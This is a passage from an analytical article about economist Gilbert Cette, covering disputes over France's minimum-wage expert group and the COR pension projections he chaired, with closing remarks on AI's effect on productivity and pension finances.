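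Some unions blamed the choice of members. The CFTC (2017), a smaller confederation, said the members represented a single school of economics. The CGT, in its December 2019 memo *Note rapport d'experts Non coup de pouce au Smic*, singled out André Zylberberg, Cette's co-author and a member from 2017, who had compared economists who disagreed with him to deniers. The CFDT was less hostile. In *Reforme du SMIC*, Minin (2017) agreed with the group in rejecting regional and youth rates but thought the annual argument over the SMIC hid the real problems with pay.

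In its memo, the CGT also challenged the economics, arguing that French employees are productive enough to justify their cost and that poor households spend almost all of any increase, which helps firms sell more. But French output per hour is high partly because people with low productivity are more often out of work, as Cette's research suggests, so the average is weak evidence about the productivity of people whom a higher SMIC might exclude from work.

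The CGT had a better case against the *prime d'activité*. People earn no pension rights on it, and taxpayers cover part of the cost of labour while employers benefit. It also depends on the couple's income, so a woman on the SMIC may receive nothing if her partner earns more, whereas she would get a rise in the SMIC regardless. The group replied in 2017 that the benefit rewards work and should carry the same social recognition as a wage. It accepted that people probably did not see it that way, and suggested bringing the payment of wages and benefit closer together. The two sides partly pursue different aims, since a benefit based on household income is better at reducing poverty, while a wage gives each employee an income of their own.

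The group could answer criticism of its membership by pointing out that since 2013 it has had to hear unions and employers and attach their opinions to its report. In 2017 it also suggested involving them more closely if the government changed the formula. Critics wanted them to be members. In November 2022 deputies in the Assemblée nationale rejected an amendment that would have added union and employer representatives to the group and allowed members to record their disagreement. A year later the CGT (2023) asked for a new, more diverse council on pay to write the report instead.

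The unions are right about the pattern, but it began before Cette became chair and continued after he left. In November 2025 the group under Carcillo again advised against a discretionary increase and called for a change to the formula, which still included both prices and wages. Different economists may have reached the same answer because the evidence supports it, or because governments chose people who already agreed. The advice stayed the same as unemployment fell from 9.7% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2024, so it is hard to tell what conditions would lead the group to support a discretionary increase.

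The CFTC suggested following the model of the British Low Pay Commission, which includes people from unions and business and has recommended large increases. But the British government had asked it to raise the adult minimum wage to 60% of the median wage by 2020, if the economy allowed. The SMIC was already 62.5% of the French median in 2024, so a commission on the British model might also have been cautious in France.

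## NEOMA, the pensions council and writing on AI since 2022

### Teaching at NEOMA

NEOMA Business School (2021) announced Cette's appointment on 1 July 2021, six months before he started. The school planned for him to teach on its Master in Management and give talks to its students and to preparatory classes. In an interview with the school shortly before he arrived, he said he wanted to show students how economic reforms begin and how governments apply them and monitor the results.

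He also described a recent Banque de France working paper on self-employment. France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had promoted freelance work, partly to create jobs and bring undeclared work into the open. According to the paper, freelance work had replaced salaried jobs without increasing the total number of jobs.

For Cette, the big open question was why productivity had grown so little in fifteen years of rapid technological change. He thought only faster productivity growth could pay for the climate transition, an ageing population and lower public debt while meeting demands for higher living standards.

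The biography printed with the interview lists him as a member of the Conseil national de productivité (CNP), France's national productivity board. In 2016 the European Union recommended that euro-area countries set up such boards to analyse productivity and competitiveness. The biography mixes past and current posts without dates, so it is unclear when he served.

### Appointment to the pensions council

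France has a pay-as-you-go pension system, in which today's workers pay for today's pensions. Lionel Jospin's government created the COR in 2000 to provide independent projections of the system's finances. According to La retraite en clair (2023), a public information site, the council has 42 members: the chair, 8 members of parliament, 9 representatives of the state, 16 from unions and professional organisations, 2 from family and pensioner associations, and 6 people chosen for their expertise. It must publish a report by 15 June each year.

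The Council of Ministers appointed Cette in October 2023 to replace Pierre-Louis Bras, who had chaired the COR for nine years. A few months earlier, the government had pushed through a reform raising the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64. Bras had told parliamentary committees that pension spending was not getting out of control. Opponents of the reform quoted the remark, and the government criticised it.

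This background explains much of the hostility to Cette. In *Retraites*, CGT Organismes sociaux, the CGT's federation for social security staff, accused President Macron of dismissing Bras for being too accommodating to the reform's opponents and replacing him with an ally. In November 2023, the deputy Sylvain Carrière submitted a written question, *Nomination à la présidence du Conseil d'orientation aux retraites (COR)*, in which he called Cette a long-standing Macron supporter and cited his advice against a discretionary increase in the SMIC. Carrière asked how the government had chosen Cette and how it would guarantee his neutrality. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2024.

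The economist Henri Sterdyniak, in *COR 2025, un rapport répétitif…* (2025), thought the government should have chosen a senior civil servant of undisputed neutrality to head the COR, as it had in the past. The objection is reasonable, since the council is meant to build agreement between unions, employers and the state. In early 2025 the government asked the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, for a separate report on pension finances. UNIRS-Solidaires, in its union newsletter for pensioners, *Note n° 130 aux retraitées et retraités adhérant à Solidaires* (2025), took this as a sign that the government distrusted the COR even with Cette in charge.

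### What drives the projected deficit

The share of GDP that France spends on pensions depends on two ratios:

pension spending ÷ GDP = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ output per worker)

With 56 pensioners per 100 workers and an average pension equal to a quarter of output per worker, pension spending is 14% of GDP, close to the current figure. Sterdyniak reports that the COR's 2025 projections showed about 67 pensioners per 100 workers in 2050. If pensions kept pace with output per worker, spending would reach almost 17% of GDP. The COR projected only 14.2%, because it expected pensions to fall well behind wages.

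Faster productivity growth improves the pension system's accounts largely by making pensioners poorer relative to workers. Most basic pensions rise with prices, while the COR assumes that hourly pay rises with productivity. If productivity grows by 0.7% a year, real wages rise by 15% in 20 years, and a pension that only follows prices falls by 13% relative to wages. With growth of 1%, it falls by 18%.

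Unemployment has a smaller effect than productivity growth. A higher unemployment rate lowers employment and GDP, but the gap stops widening once unemployment reaches its assumed long-term level, while a difference in productivity growth builds up every year.

Fertility has almost no effect for two decades, since children born now will not start work until the 2040s. After that, a low birth rate means fewer workers and a smaller GDP to support the same number of pensioners.

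Revenue also falls as a share of GDP, mostly because the state pays less into some pension schemes, which has little to do with ageing. The state must by law balance its civil service pension scheme every year, and it also subsidises some special schemes. The COR expects spending on these schemes to shrink relative to GDP, so in its 2026 projections the state's balancing payments drop from 1.9% of GDP to 1.1% by 2070.

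### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The COR (2025) projected a deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2070. The COR (2026) raised this to 2.4%. It kept the same assumptions on productivity and unemployment but adopted new population projections from INSEE.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in labour productivity, from 2040 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 7% | 7% |
| Children per woman | 1.8 | 1.45 |
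| Net migration per year | 70,000 | 150,000 |
| Pension spending in 2070, share of GDP | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| Pension revenue in 2070, share of GDP | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Deficit in 2045, share of GDP | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Deficit in 2070, share of GDP | 1.4% | 2.4% |

The lower birth rate was the main reason for the larger deficit. More generous assumptions about Agirc-Arrco, the supplementary scheme for private-sector employees, also contributed from 2038. Up to 2045 the changes roughly cancelled out. Higher migration and slower gains in life expectancy improved the accounts, while a weaker economy and the suspension of the 2023 reform worsened them.

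The increase was not very surprising. French women were already having about 1.6 children on average in 2024, and in a test in the 2025 report, that figure added 0.6 points to the 2070 deficit. The council had knowingly kept the old assumption of 1.8 so that unions and employers, then negotiating over the 2023 reform, could work with familiar numbers.

Cette's critics focused on productivity instead. The council's 2024 report had assumed productivity growth of 1% a year in its main scenario. In its account of the council's meeting, *Réunion du COR du jeudi 12 juin 2025* (2025), the FSU union said Cette had secured the switch to 0.7% to make the deficit look worse. The council said it made the change to use the same assumptions as the Cour des comptes.

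The new figure increases the projected deficit, but it is hard to call pessimistic. Sterdyniak, who also objected to it, put actual productivity growth since 2014 at only 0.11% a year. He noted that Cette had expected new technology and Macron's reforms to produce faster growth. The 2025 report also made an assumption about fertility that reduced the projected deficit.

In the 2026 report, the projected deficit depends heavily on these choices. The 2070 deficit is 3.1% of GDP with productivity growth of 0.4%, and 1.7% with growth of 1%. Assuming fertility of 1.2 or 1.7 children per woman moves the deficit by about a percentage point in either direction. The system stays in deficit in all three productivity scenarios, but the size of the 2070 deficit is little more than a rough estimate.

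### Whether the COR proposed retirement at 67.6

Shortly before publication, franceinfo wrongly reported in *Le Conseil d'orientation des retraites va revoir à la hausse sa prévision* (2026) that the COR proposed raising the legal retirement age to 67.6 by 2070. The figure is a calculation of the average age at which people would have to retire, and the council explicitly said it was not a reform proposal.

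In COR's *Le pilotage de l'équilibre financier du système de retraite* (2026), the chapter that contains the figure, the council worked out how far each measure would have to go to balance the system on its own:

- **Later retirement.** The average retirement age would rise to 67.6 in 2070, three years above the 64.6 expected under current rules.
- **Lower pensions.** The average pension would fall from 45.3% of average earnings to 37.9%.
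- **Higher contributions and taxes.** The rate needed to fund pensions would be 35.6%, compared with 30.0% under current rules.

The calculations leave out effects on the wider economy. The same chapter describes later retirement as the only option that increases output, so readers could easily conclude that the council preferred it. The Cour des comptes was more direct in November 2026, recommending a higher legal age, tighter limits on early retirement and smaller pension increases, as Delacroix (2026) reported in *Retraite à 65 ans*.

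### The dispute of June 2025

The same ambiguity had caused a public row a year earlier. On 5 June 2025, while unions and employers were still negotiating over the 2023 reform, a majority of deputies voted for a resolution to repeal it. The next day, a Friday before a long weekend, the press received a draft of the COR's annual report that the council had not yet discussed or adopted. The FSU says that Cette arranged this himself.

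The draft gave retirement ages of 64.3 in 2030, 65.9 in 2045 and 66.5 in 2070. These were probably averages, like the 67.6 in the later report, but critics took them for legal ages. According to the FSU, Cette presented later retirement as the only solution. In the draft's table rating the options, later retirement scored a double plus.

On 10 June the union confederation Solidaires attacked what it called the chair's bad ideas. Two days later the council met to adopt the report. Members mocked the table, asking what two pluses were worth compared with one, and it was removed from the text. The FSU also had a paragraph removed that said the deficit would be about €42 billion larger if the state paid private-sector contribution rates for its civil servants and gave no subsidies to special schemes.

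The dispute over the €42 billion is whether the state's balancing payments are normal pension revenue or a hidden deficit. Part of the payments reflects the small number of civil servants contributing for each retired one. In its 2026 report, the COR cited a study by the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute, that corrected for this and other differences. The study put the scheme's corrected employer contribution rate for 2020 at 34.7% of pay, well below the official 82.4% but above the private-sector rate. The €42 billion figure therefore overstated the problem, although a smaller gap remained.

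In the adopted summary, the council listed four ways to balance the system, which governments could use alone or in combination: slower growth in pensions, higher employee contributions, higher employer contributions and later retirement. It still described the first three as harmful to output and the fourth as helpful, but added that later retirement could temporarily increase unemployment and shift costs to unemployment and sickness benefits. The full report kept the calculated retirement ages.

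Jean-Marie Harribey (2025), in *Premiers éléments sur le rapport du COR 2025*, thought the final version barely softened the draft, and that the damage was already done because few people noticed the corrections. The Comité de suivi des retraites (2025), the official committee that monitors the pension system, dates publication to 12 June, while Sterdyniak gives 13 June. The negotiations failed on 23 June. According to UNIRS-Solidaires, the three union confederations still taking part had accepted retirement at 64 in return for concessions on other points, but Medef, the main employers' federation, rejected the draft agreement at the final meeting.

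Sterdyniak acknowledged that the press discussed an unadopted draft every year. In 2026, franceinfo and other outlets again reported on the draft several days before the COR (2026) published its report on 11 June. The 2025 draft was different because it featured the chair's own argument so prominently. The council's members toned the argument down, but only after the press had reported it.

### Cette's case for later retirement

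Cette argues that lower pensions and higher employee contributions leave households with less to spend, and that higher employer contributions make labour more expensive, which discourages hiring and investment. All three reduce GDP, so the state collects less tax and has more trouble paying for schools, hospitals and policing. Later retirement increases the number of people available for work. Once employment has risen to match, GDP and tax receipts are higher.

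The last step relies on unemployment eventually returning to an equilibrium rate, an idea Cette had also used in his work on the 35-hour week. If the rate is the same in the long run, a larger labour force means more jobs.

In March 2026 the COR compared simulations by three teams, from the Treasury, the research institute OFCE and I-MIP, a laboratory linked to the Paris School of Economics. The teams estimated that raising the minimum retirement age by one year would increase GDP by 0.5% to 0.7% after ten years and add 160,000 to 250,000 jobs. Cutting pensions by €6 billion would reduce GDP by 0.1% to 0.2% over the same period, and raising employer contributions by the same amount would reduce it by 0.1% to 0.3%.

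These figures support the direction of Cette's argument, but the measures being compared differ in size. After ten years, the extra year of work improves the public finances by 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP, while each €6 billion measure improves them by 0.1% at most. The estimates for later retirement also become less certain over time, and the estimated GDP gain after 20 years ranges from 0.1% to 0.8%. In the short term, higher spending on other benefits would offset nearly a third of the savings on pensions, according to earlier government estimates cited by the COR.

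The council added that longer careers leave people with less free time, so higher GDP does not necessarily make them better off. In *Reculer ou avancer l'âge de la retraite ?*, François Ecalle (2026) looked at what happened after France raised the minimum retirement age in 2010. Employment grew over the following decade, including among older workers, and he saw no lasting rise in unemployment. Other things also changed in those years, which weakens this evidence, but it still counts against the fear of permanent mass unemployment among older people.

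### The replies

Sterdyniak mainly objected that society, rather than the COR's chair, should choose between retirement age, pensions and contributions. He also disputed the need for more workers. Official unemployment was about 7%, but his broader measure, which includes discouraged jobseekers and half of those in involuntary part-time work, was about 14%. He also argued that the COR's method added jobs almost automatically when the retirement age rose, without accounting for the difficulty people in their early sixties have staying employed.

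Cette preferred higher contributions. One extra percentage point would have balanced the system until 2035 under the 2025 projections. He argued that higher employee contributions do not depress the economy if they pay for equally higher pensions. This is correct, but the COR was examining contributions that close a deficit, where no extra pension spending makes up for the lost income.

Harribey argued that nobody had proved that later retirement raises output. He noted that French growth had slowed during thirty years of pension reforms, while working lives grew longer. The slowdown affected most rich countries and had many causes, so it is weak evidence about the reforms' effects. His evidence on older workers is more persuasive. At 61, about a quarter of people in France are neither employed nor retired. After age 50, people with severe limitations in daily life spend an average of 8.5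 years without a job or a pension, compared with 1.8 years for those without limitations. A later retirement age can lengthen that wait without adding to output.

Unions blamed the deficit on missing revenue. Solidaires' *Retraites* (2025) called for equal pay for women, higher wages and a review of €80 billion in exemptions from social contributions. It also pointed out that the COR had forecast deficits for 2022 and 2023, years in which the system ran surpluses.

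The revenue argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. If revenue kept its current share of GDP, the 2070 deficit would be 0.3% on the 2025 report's figures, but 1.4% on the 2026 figures because lower fertility pushes up spending. Harribey had calculated that contributions and taxes would need to be 3.2 points higher in 2070 than under existing rules. The COR now puts the increase needed at 5.6 points.

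Solidaires (2026) again accused the council and Cette of stressing the most pessimistic assumption, although the report also tested lower fertility and lower productivity growth. The free-market commentator Yves Bourdillon (2026) instead complained in *Le COR confirme que notre système de retraite va tout droit dans le mur* that the council had spent years pretending all was well.

### AI and productivity

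In December 2024, Cette and the economist Éric Chaney published an article on the consequences of artificial intelligence for jobs and productivity. He also wrote a 2026 paper on AI adoption in EU countries with Océane Vernerey and Giuseppe Nicoletti, who has also written with him on regulation.

The COR gave AI very little space in its 2025 summary. It listed AI's uncertain effect on the labour market among several reasons why long-term projections had become harder. Harribey thought this was no longer good enough for a council that makes projections to 2070.

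The COR's productivity scenarios give a rough idea of how AI could affect pension finances. If AI raised annual productivity growth from the 0.7% the COR assumes to 1%, the 2070 deficit would fall from 2.4% to 1.7% of GDP. If the same relationship held at higher growth rates, eliminating the deficit would take growth of about 1.7% a year. Pensioners would then fall even further behind workers unless the government changed the link between pensions and prices. If AI instead left unemployment at 10%, pension spending in 2070 would be about 0.4% of GDP higher than in the main scenario.
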